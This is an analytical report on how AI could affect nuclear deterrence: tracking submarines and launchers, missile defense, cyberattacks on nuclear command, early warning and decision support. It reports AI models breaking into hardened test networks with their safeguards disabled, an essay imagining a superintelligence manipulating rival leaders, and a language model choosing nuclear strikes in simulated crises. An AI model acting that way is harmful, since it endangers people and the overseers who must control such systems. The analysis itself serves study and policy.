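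Better software would help by reducing false alarms. Suppose a navy searches 30 million square miles of ocean, divided into 3 million patches of 10 square miles each. If the software wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000 empty patches, each sweep produces about 300 false contacts. Reducing that rate to one in a million would leave about three, few enough for drones to check. But the software can reach that rate and still detect real submarines only if the sensors record some difference between a submarine and the sea around it.

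The drones may be the harder part. Horowitz notes that their size, weight and power limit what they can do, and that underwater communication is slow and difficult. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report submarines passing through. Even there, he thinks, deploying enough of them would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. The defender can jam the sensors, tow decoys or broadcast recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and protect those waters with their own sensors.

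From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the Navy could track almost all of the Soviet ballistic missile submarines, while Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once. Both accounts suggest that a country can take years to correct such a weakness. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

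### Finding mobile launchers

Land-based launchers look more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which satellites and drones can photograph. Winter-Levy considers machine learning well suited to finding them. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China's military parades in Beijing provide pictures of its launchers for training a classifier.

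Truck-mounted launchers are hard to hit because they keep moving after a satellite photographs them. A launcher traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of its photographed position after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometers. If the attacker needs twenty minutes to relay the position and deliver a warhead, the area grows to more than 1,250 square kilometers, although roads and terrain rule out much of it. According to Winter-Levy, most unclassified studies assume that the attacker would blanket such an area with nuclear warheads. Software that halves the delay reduces the area by three quarters, so the attacker could cover more launchers with the same arsenal.

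Driving mobile launchers twice as fast quadruples the area an attacker must search. Lalwani lists other simple measures for the defender, including nets over roads, dummy launchers, and moving at night or under cloud. Moving at night or under cloud will become less useful as countries launch more radar satellites, which work in both conditions. Pimpale writes that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. In a war, the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, at the risk of escalating the conflict.

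Even Pimpale grants that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Horowitz thinks an attacker would hesitate because so many steps could go wrong, except perhaps in a surprise attack. AI threatens mobile launchers sooner than submarines. That matters most for countries that rely on those launchers and have few submarines at sea.

### Intercepting what survives

A long-range missile is in flight for about half an hour, and in that time the defense has to detect it, predict its path and hit a warhead traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Missiles can also release decoys such as light balloons, which follow the same path in space as a heavy warhead.

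Pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each of 11 warheads would stop all 11 about 63 percent of the time, if the interceptors' failures were independent. If a single surviving submarine fired 200 warheads, the 44 interceptors would destroy about 24, and about 176 would get through.

AI could improve missile tracking and help tell warheads from decoys. But a classifier would need data on what the decoys look like, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or stage misleading missile tests. Better recognition also wouldn't make up for a shortage of interceptors.

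Pimpale therefore focuses mainly on price, using the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender spends only a tenth as much as the attacker and can afford to keep up. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number is so large partly because satellites in low orbits spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth.

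Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. AI could take over much of both. But the remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the product, so eliminating the other categories would cut costs by a factor of only two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, manufacturing and components would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale thinks they would, because the price of a component often reflects design and testing more than materials. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

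A rival also has cheaper options than matching every interceptor with a missile. It can add decoys, attack the satellites or deliver weapons by another route. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a US missile defense that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Even if the cost fell tenfold, it would still be $350 billion.

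### Breaking into command systems

An attacker who couldn't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. Bombs alone are unlikely to stop it. Some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and airborne command posts are hard to track. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have told commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a dead-hand system for the same situation.

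Cyberattack is harder to assess, and Winter-Levy calls it the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems. An intruder might disable a warning sensor or delay an order long enough for warheads to land. But the intruder would have to keep access undetected for months or years, and could not test the attack on the real network. Nuclear-armed states also use several separate networks with different software and radio frequencies. Pimpale himself thinks an attacker is unlikely to break into a launch-on-warning system outright, and more likely to confuse or delay it.

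AI has recently become much better at breaking into computer networks. Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had designed as its hardest test, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and had not deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

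The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. A more important difference is that some nuclear command networks have no connection to the internet, so an attacker would first have to get code inside, for instance through a bribed technician, a software update or a spare part. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded partly by running experiments on the network and building tools as it went. A model outside an isolated network can't do that. Its operators would have to write the attack in advance for a system they had never seen, and hope it worked at the right minute.

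The result is more relevant to the ordinary networks around nuclear forces, such as those of contractors, maintenance depots and intelligence offices. Competent engineers had secured Zero Energy, and the models still got through for less than the price of a plane ticket, so attackers can afford many attempts. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, but this helps only if they can repair old military equipment as fast as the models find its faults.

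Two other tests suggest that a network's layout matters as much as the attacker's skill. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on unfamiliar industrial control systems, in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The models took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the equipment controls. But *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model gained full control of one machine but failed to reach any other, because the network gave each machine its own barriers. That account comes from Zero Networks, a security company.

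The layout of a nuclear command network also affects the risk of war. Schneider (2026) argues that a network with a few central hubs is efficient but invites deliberate attack, since an enemy can hope to disable it in a single attack. A complex network that also carries communications for conventional forces is more likely to cause unintended escalation.

### What players did with a cyber weapon

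No historical record shows how leaders behave when they believe they can disable an enemy's nuclear command. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied this using wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

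The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch, for an unknown length of time. They told other teams that the neighbor had the same weapon. The remaining teams faced both conditions or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the cyber weapon, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
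|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

None of the teams with a vulnerability but no cyber weapon fired first, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability to fire at all. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. The teams with a cyber weapon took greater risks. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included a cyberattack in their plans anyway.

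Players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability, even though they read almost identical descriptions of the two. The vulnerability took longer to affect their decisions. Some teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or proposed automatic retaliation, so that a cyberattack could not prevent their forces from responding. One team ordered its commanders to fire nuclear weapons even if the neighbor attacked only the command system.

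The percentages come from groups of only a few dozen teams each. The players faced no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more effective weapon than any state is likely to have. The results are therefore poor estimates of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, but better evidence of which belief is more dangerous. AI could increase that danger by producing promising cyber weapons that nobody can test on the target.

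### What fear alone can do

A state can frighten its rival without being able to carry out a disarming strike. Suppose neither side knows p for the ten launchers, but both think it lies between 90 and 99 percent. A cautious attacker plans for 90 percent and holds back, because the strike would fail about two times in three. The defender, if also cautious, plans for 99 percent and is alarmed, because at that value the strike would succeed nine times in ten.

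The defender can respond by building more weapons. With 50 launchers instead of 10, the chance of losing them all at p = 99 percent falls from 90 to 61 percent, but the rival may then decide that it needs more weapons too. Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper to adopt than building launchers, but it adds danger from false alarms. A government can also let lower commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, which increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Winter-Levy adds that launchers driven faster will have more accidents, and that submarines told to limit their communications will be harder to control.

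Pimpale expects much the same reactions before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors. The alarmed and the sceptical authors largely agree on this point. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders will react in time to keep their ability to retaliate, and they regard that reaction as an arms race with its own dangers.

Horowitz argues that a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons within minutes may accept AI software that it would otherwise reject. Governments confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to take risks with automation, and armed forces generally want weapons that work and that they control. If he is right, AI would enter nuclear command first in countries with small or exposed arsenals, which are often the ones outsiders know least about.

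The evidence that leaders would react this way is thin. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 crisis games in which the organizers varied what experienced national security officials knew about a rival's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the officials' strategy. But a general statement about a rival's AI is less alarming than a report that it has found three of your submarines, and a crisis game is too short to show an arms race.

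Rapid AI progress would make these reactions harder to manage. Winter-Levy sees dangerous gaps when AI improves one side's abilities faster than the other side adapts. A rival would have years of warning about thousands of new satellites, but none about better software for reading images that a country already collects, so the rival would have to guess. AI can also help the defender. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) lists more resilient deterrents and greater confidence in warning among AI's possible benefits, and recommends that the United States redesign its old nuclear systems instead of simply replacing them.

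### Could AI-enabled forces replace nuclear threats?

Better conventional forces can reduce the need for nuclear threats to deter a limited attack, such as an invasion by sea. Deterring a nuclear attack is harder, because the opponent must expect unacceptable losses even if its first strike succeeds.

Cyber weapons are poorly suited to taking over the deterrent role of nuclear weapons. The Booz Allen test suggests that AI could help an attacker damage power stations or factories, but operators can often repair equipment, and nobody can predict how much of it an attack will reach. A nuclear warhead will destroy a city regardless of the opponent's software security. A cyber threat also deters less if it stays secret, but revealing how it works helps the opponent block it.

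*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that conventional and cyber forces could replace nuclear weapons in a disarming strike. A government might find such a strike easier to order because it would not have to use nuclear weapons first. But it would still need to destroy just as many launchers, since any that survived would still carry nuclear warheads.

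Pimpale thinks that a country able to disarm its rivals could make them give way without a war. The sceptics reply that superior strength has rarely been enough against a nuclear-armed state. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy sees firm limits on what the United States can force Russia to do on matters it cares about. He thinks disputes between nuclear powers depend more on which side will accept the greater risk. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. These cases count against the idea that wealth or technology alone makes other countries obey. They are weaker evidence about a rival that had lost its ability to retaliate, because Russia and North Korea have kept theirs.

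An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, considers how the stronger side might avoid retaliation by weakening its opponent gradually, or by manipulating the opponent's leaders, so that no single moment ever seemed to them worth a nuclear war. The essay is close to the sceptics on a direct first strike, which it says could succeed with a large technological lead but is too uncertain to justify attempting. As long as some of an opponent's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, a state that gave up its own and relied on AI-enabled forces would therefore be exposed to nuclear threats it could not answer in kind.

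Some writers have applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance by building a superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centers. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The main objection is that nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable event, while sabotage would have to come before a threshold that nobody can define or easily observe. A government might act too late, or attack a project that posed no such danger. Pimpale discusses sabotage as an option for a country that has fallen behind, but warns that it would work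 only if done early and that attacks on data centers would probably start wars.

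## Would AI make nuclear warning and decisions safer?

AI could prevent some false alarms of nuclear attack, mainly those caused by broken equipment or by harmless events that sensors have recorded many times. It would probably help less when the sensor data look valid but an attack would make no political or military sense. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect new AI to enter US nuclear command mainly through early warning and decision support, with rapid retargeting as a secondary use. Warning and retargeting carry different dangers, because an officer can check a warning against a second sensor, but nobody can recall a missile flying toward the wrong target.

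### Early warning

Missile attack detection is already mostly automated. Saltini and colleagues describe programs that compare satellite and radar readings with preset thresholds and generate alerts automatically.

Newer AI would replace some of the fixed thresholds with patterns learned from past launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify likely missiles, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect changes in a sensor's readings that suggest a malfunction.

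In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or directly to other machines. The project concerns missile defense and threats in space, but some of the same radars also warn of nuclear attack.

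A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90 percent turn out to be real. Engineers can test the score's accuracy for ordinary missile launches but not for a large nuclear attack.

### Three false alarms and a computer model

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had loaded a training tape into a computer connected to the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alarm within minutes.

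In the 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise reproduces everything the sensors would report, so only someone who looked beyond the data could recognize it as false. Lin's argument applies to software that receives the same data as the screens, but a program with its own connection to the satellites and radars could have noticed that their data did not match the tape, as the officers did.

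The false alarms of June 3 and 6, 1980 had a simpler cause. A computer chip worth less than a dollar failed and put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds, then none, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers saw that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors had detected no missiles. Software that looks for faulty readings would probably have caught the error, but so would a simple rule that compared each message with the sensor data, without any machine learning.

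On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. In fact, the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning center south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. He also said he had been far from certain. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and other officers might have stopped the alarm after him, but his report kept it from reaching the leadership as a confirmed attack.

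A modern classifier trained on many examples of sunlit clouds might avoid that mistake. But in 1983 the satellite system had been in full service for only about a year, so a classifier trained on its records might never have seen that combination of sun, cloud and orbit. Petrov could assess an unfamiliar reading because he knew something about how wars start.

The Soviet VRYAN program, named from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack", tried to compute the political side of the problem. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet analysts considered 60 percent safe and anything below 40 percent dangerous. By 1984 the figure had fallen to about 45 percent.

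The model's basic error was to treat a decline in relative strength as evidence that an attack was becoming likely. The United States was growing stronger, but it was not preparing a surprise attack. In a related intelligence program, Moscow told KGB officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late at night in government ministries or unusual blood-donation drives. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, many of them did not believe war was near but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation, which made matters worse.

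In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert level in response. Historians still disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to believing that an attack was imminent. Machine learning would not have corrected the bias in VRYAN, the Soviet program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, because a language model summarizing the same reports would have repeated it.

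### How much one alarm proves

A very accurate sensor can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack.

Over 10 million checks, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, or about 9 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

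chance of attack after an alarm = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, this second alarm is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as at any other time (0.99 ÷ 0.0001), and the chance of an attack rises from 9 percent to about 99.9 percent.

This is why the US checks satellite warnings against radar. Sunlit clouds can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but not on a radar. But if one AI model interprets the data from both, both alarms may be false for the same reason. The model may have learned the same mistaken assumption about how an attack appears on both sensors, or it may classify an ambiguous radar signal as a missile because the satellite has already reported one. The table assumes that the first alarm is false and varies the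 chance that the second sensor will repeat it.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Chance of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% |
| Always | 9% |

Even if the second sensor repeats only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, the odds that an attack is real when both sound an alarm are only about even. Officers who still believed the errors were independent would report near certainty. The danger would be smaller if different teams built separate models for the satellites and the radars, provided they did not train them on the same simulated attacks. It would also help if radar operators reached a judgment before seeing the satellite result.

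If AI software cut a single sensor's false alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, without missing more attacks, then by the same arithmetic the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. Crews would also have a tenth as many false alarms to respond to.

The result depends just as much on what people believe beforehand. In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and one alarm from the original sensor would then raise it to 91 percent. VRYAN is worrying because a program that exaggerates the risk of war makes the next technical false alarm far more convincing.

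### Attacks that no model has seen

Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a classifier has no real example of one to learn from. Warning satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, as well as missiles fired in conventional wars. These records help a classifier recognize a single launch, but they include no attack by hundreds of nuclear missiles with decoys and jamming, and no sensor data from a continent where nuclear explosions have already destroyed some radars.

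To be 95 percent confident that a warning system's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm, which they can collect during ordinary operations. To be equally confident that the system detects at least 99 percent of large nuclear attacks, they would need about 300 such attacks without a miss. There have been none, so they must use simulations, and a model trained on simulations learns the assumptions of the people who wrote them. The model might also give its highest confidence scores when the incoming data resemble a simulation, as the data from the 1979 tape did.

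Ordinary days are also a poor guide to a crisis, when both sides may move submarines, fire missiles in exercises and interfere with each other's satellites. False alarms could become more frequent just as leaders become more likely to believe them.

An opponent can deliberately cause errors with adversarial inputs, which are signals or objects altered so that a machine-learning system misreads them. A person would often barely notice the changes. Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85 percent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had studied that classifier in detail, which would be much harder to do with a secret military system.

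Hot exhaust is also harder to disguise than a road sign. An attacker would probably have more success manipulating data that people prepare in advance, such as images of launcher bases, or the examples used to train the model. Most states would want to hide an attack rather than fake one, since a fake could provoke retaliation against them. But a third country or a terrorist group might see some advantage in making two nuclear powers believe they were at war.

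### Decision support

Decision support software sorts information, forecasts outcomes or proposes options for the person who decides. According to Saltini and colleagues, US systems already automate several of these tasks. They assess incoming threats, track which nuclear forces are ready, and show leaders their options and the consequences. Once a person has decided, software can also write the emergency message that carries the order.

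New AI could summarize intelligence, simulate how an opponent might respond, and draft options that are not in existing plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, explained the appeal in November 2024, saying he would rather give a president the options he asked for in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), an article on the defense news site TWZ.

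AI could make a president's choice less extreme by drafting new strike plans quickly. A president with about seven minutes to decide will usually have to choose from plans that officers wrote earlier. If Russia had fired a few missiles at remote bases, a smaller response drafted for that attack might be better than any existing plan. But planners and lawyers can review existing plans for months, and they would have only minutes to review a new one. They might miss, for instance, that its missiles would fly over a third country, which could mistake them for an attack on itself.

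Software can also narrow the options without anyone intending it. If a program presents three strikes and estimates the deaths from each, it may leave out the option of waiting. The estimates may look equally reliable even if one is based on good data about blast damage and another on a guess about how an enemy leader will react.

Lin describes an extreme version, in which automated systems process the sensor data and send the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human would still be in the loop, but would know only what the software had reported about the attack. According to TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command acknowledged part of this problem. He said that if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the output was right, and concluded that a human must be in the loop. But that human could catch the corruption only with another source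 of information.

### When people trust the machine

Automation bias has killed people in air defense. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

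Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first made their own judgment. Some then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as highly tested and competent in some cases but not in others.

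People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected the results. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

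Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to it and better calibrated. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. It also notes that harm can come from decisions higher up, such as when an organization orders its staff to use a flawed system regardless of what individual operators think of it.

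Neither experiment closely resembled a nuclear alarm, because the participants were identifying aircraft in a survey and mistakes had no consequences for them. Real warning crews train constantly, which should make them less vulnerable than the public. The same may not be true of a president, who rarely rehearses the decision and probably knows only a little about AI, enough to be impressed by it.

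### Rapid retargeting

Nuclear planners have long used computers to calculate trajectories and match weapons to targets. Much of that work relies on fixed flight profiles and databases of known sites such as silos and bases. Adaptive targeting means changing the target list as new intelligence arrives. In the version Saltini and colleagues describe, AI would search reports from satellites, drones and other sensors, re-rank the targets, and suggest which weapon to assign to each. It could also prepare the technical data for firing. Officers would review the changes, and communications networks would send them to submarines, bombers or missile crews. After a strike, software would assess the damage and update the list.

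Conventional forces are moving faster in this direction. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one example and notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents. If Strategic Command adopted a similar tool for nuclear targets, every weakness of AI targeting would matter more.

The software might mistake a decoy for a missile launcher, or rank a target highly because an old record gives its former use, as happened with the school in Minab. It might also identify a target correctly but misjudge the consequences of striking it. If a mobile launcher moves next to a bunker that houses the enemy's leaders, the launcher's military value stays the same, but a strike would now also kill the people who could agree to stop the war. An officer with an hour to review the change would probably notice this, but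 one with two minutes and forty other changes to approve might not.

Damage assessment would also be unreliable, because nuclear explosions would disable some sensors and fill the air with smoke and dust, and no model has been trained on real images of a nuclear war. If the software wrongly reported that a target had survived, it might recommend a second nuclear strike.

How much harm an error can do depends partly on the type of weapon. Air Force Global Strike Command describes bombers with its new cruise missile as recallable and retargetable, so a crew has hours to receive a correction, while a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. Rapid retargeting could also add to an opponent's fear of a disarming strike, even if Washington wants the ability only for retaliation.

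### What the US military says it wants

In its March 2025 posture statement to Congress, Strategic Command said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It asked for data scientists and computing platforms that work at several levels of classification. In the speeches TWZ quotes, Cotton described more modest uses, such as processing surveillance data faster and tracking the status of his forces. He said Strategic Command would never have anything like the computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war by itself.

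The Air Force and Space Force have emphasized using AI for communications and maintenance. Neuman wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of a hundred possible paths an enemy had compromised. A routing error could delay a genuine order, though other routes would remain. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and help with cybersecurity.

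General Stephen Davis, who leads Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate in April 2026 that his command was already using machine learning to detect intrusions and denial-of-service attacks on its networks. His statement, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), also describes an upgrade that merges older mission planning programs into one tool that staff can use together in real time, but it does not say that the tool contains AI. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force also wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III missile maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 unconnected systems.

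Analysts interpret these signs differently. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated. They cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the command system, so their work with AI companies is little evidence of AI in launch decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They too mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command as an area of progress.

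Much less is known about other countries. Lin writes that no public information shows how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Russia inherited a large Cold War network, along with Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation. China has a simpler network and less old hardware to replace, which Saltini and colleagues think could let it adopt new technology quickly, though this doesn't show that it has. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, so Chinese crews may have much less experience of false alarms than American or Russian ones.

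India and Pakistan have more centralized systems, with command posts close to their political centers. Missiles could travel between the two countries in minutes, which makes fast software attractive but leaves little time to check its output. Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control but have not published details of how they use AI in nuclear command. No comparable public account exists for Israel or North Korea.

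### How much time AI could buy

In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), an article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued that AI could strengthen nuclear stability by improving warning and giving leaders better information and more time to decide. A leader who trusts the warning system and has time to consult advisers is less likely to launch because of a mistake.

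On Blair's timeline, the President might have about 12 minutes to decide instead of seven if software reduced both warning assessment and order transmission to seconds. Warning teams now report their assessment by about minute 4 after launch, and the Pentagon needs about two minutes to write and send an order, so the President would gain about three minutes at the beginning and two at the end. The last two would be more useful because they would give the President longer to consider radar evidence. Radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view, between minutes 10 and 15, and no software can speed that up. The three earlier minutes would come when only satellite data is available.

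As in conventional war, an armed force could instead use the time saved to launch its missiles sooner. A president could also gain far more than five minutes by deciding not to launch on warning, as long as submarines would survive to retaliate.

Lin offers five principles for weighing such costs and benefits.

- Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. Promises to keep a human "in the loop" should specify what that person does and what information the person has.
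- The risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture. A false alarm is more dangerous for a state that relies on vulnerable silos and may launch on warning.
- States should not count on agreements that limit their rivals' military AI, because inspectors could hardly verify them.
- States can reduce the risks of their own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
- AI can strengthen human control in some places. For example, it could flag signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or recognize authorized staff by the way they walk.

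For the fourth principle, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table rates missile maintenance and the three uses above against these conditions. The ratings are rough and are not Lin's own.

| Condition | Missile maintenance | Early warning | Decision support | Rapid retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
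| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes at most | Minutes in an attack, days in a slower crisis | Minutes in war, months in peacetime |
| Someone can check whether the output was right | Yes | For false alarms, but not for large attacks | Rarely | For locations, but not for political effects |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes | If crews still see the original sensor data | If staff still practice without it | If the earlier plan remains available |
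| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | By checking another sensor | By consulting advisers | For bombers, but not for missiles after launch |

Lin writes that a use becomes more sensible as it meets more of the conditions, but that the conditions have no common scale. Counting how many are met would therefore mislead, because having time to review doesn't help if nobody can recognize the error. The table also shows that the same program can be riskier in some circumstances than in others. Software that proposes new targets in peacetime, with months for review, becomes much more dangerous if a commander uses it during a nuclear war.

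## Do AI models escalate to nuclear use in simulated crises?

Language models choose nuclear weapons in some simulated crises, but how often depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. In experiments published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in almost every run of one game, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to a set of crisis questions. Planners need to understand this difference before they use such models to draft options or predict an opponent's reaction.

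### The 2024 experiments

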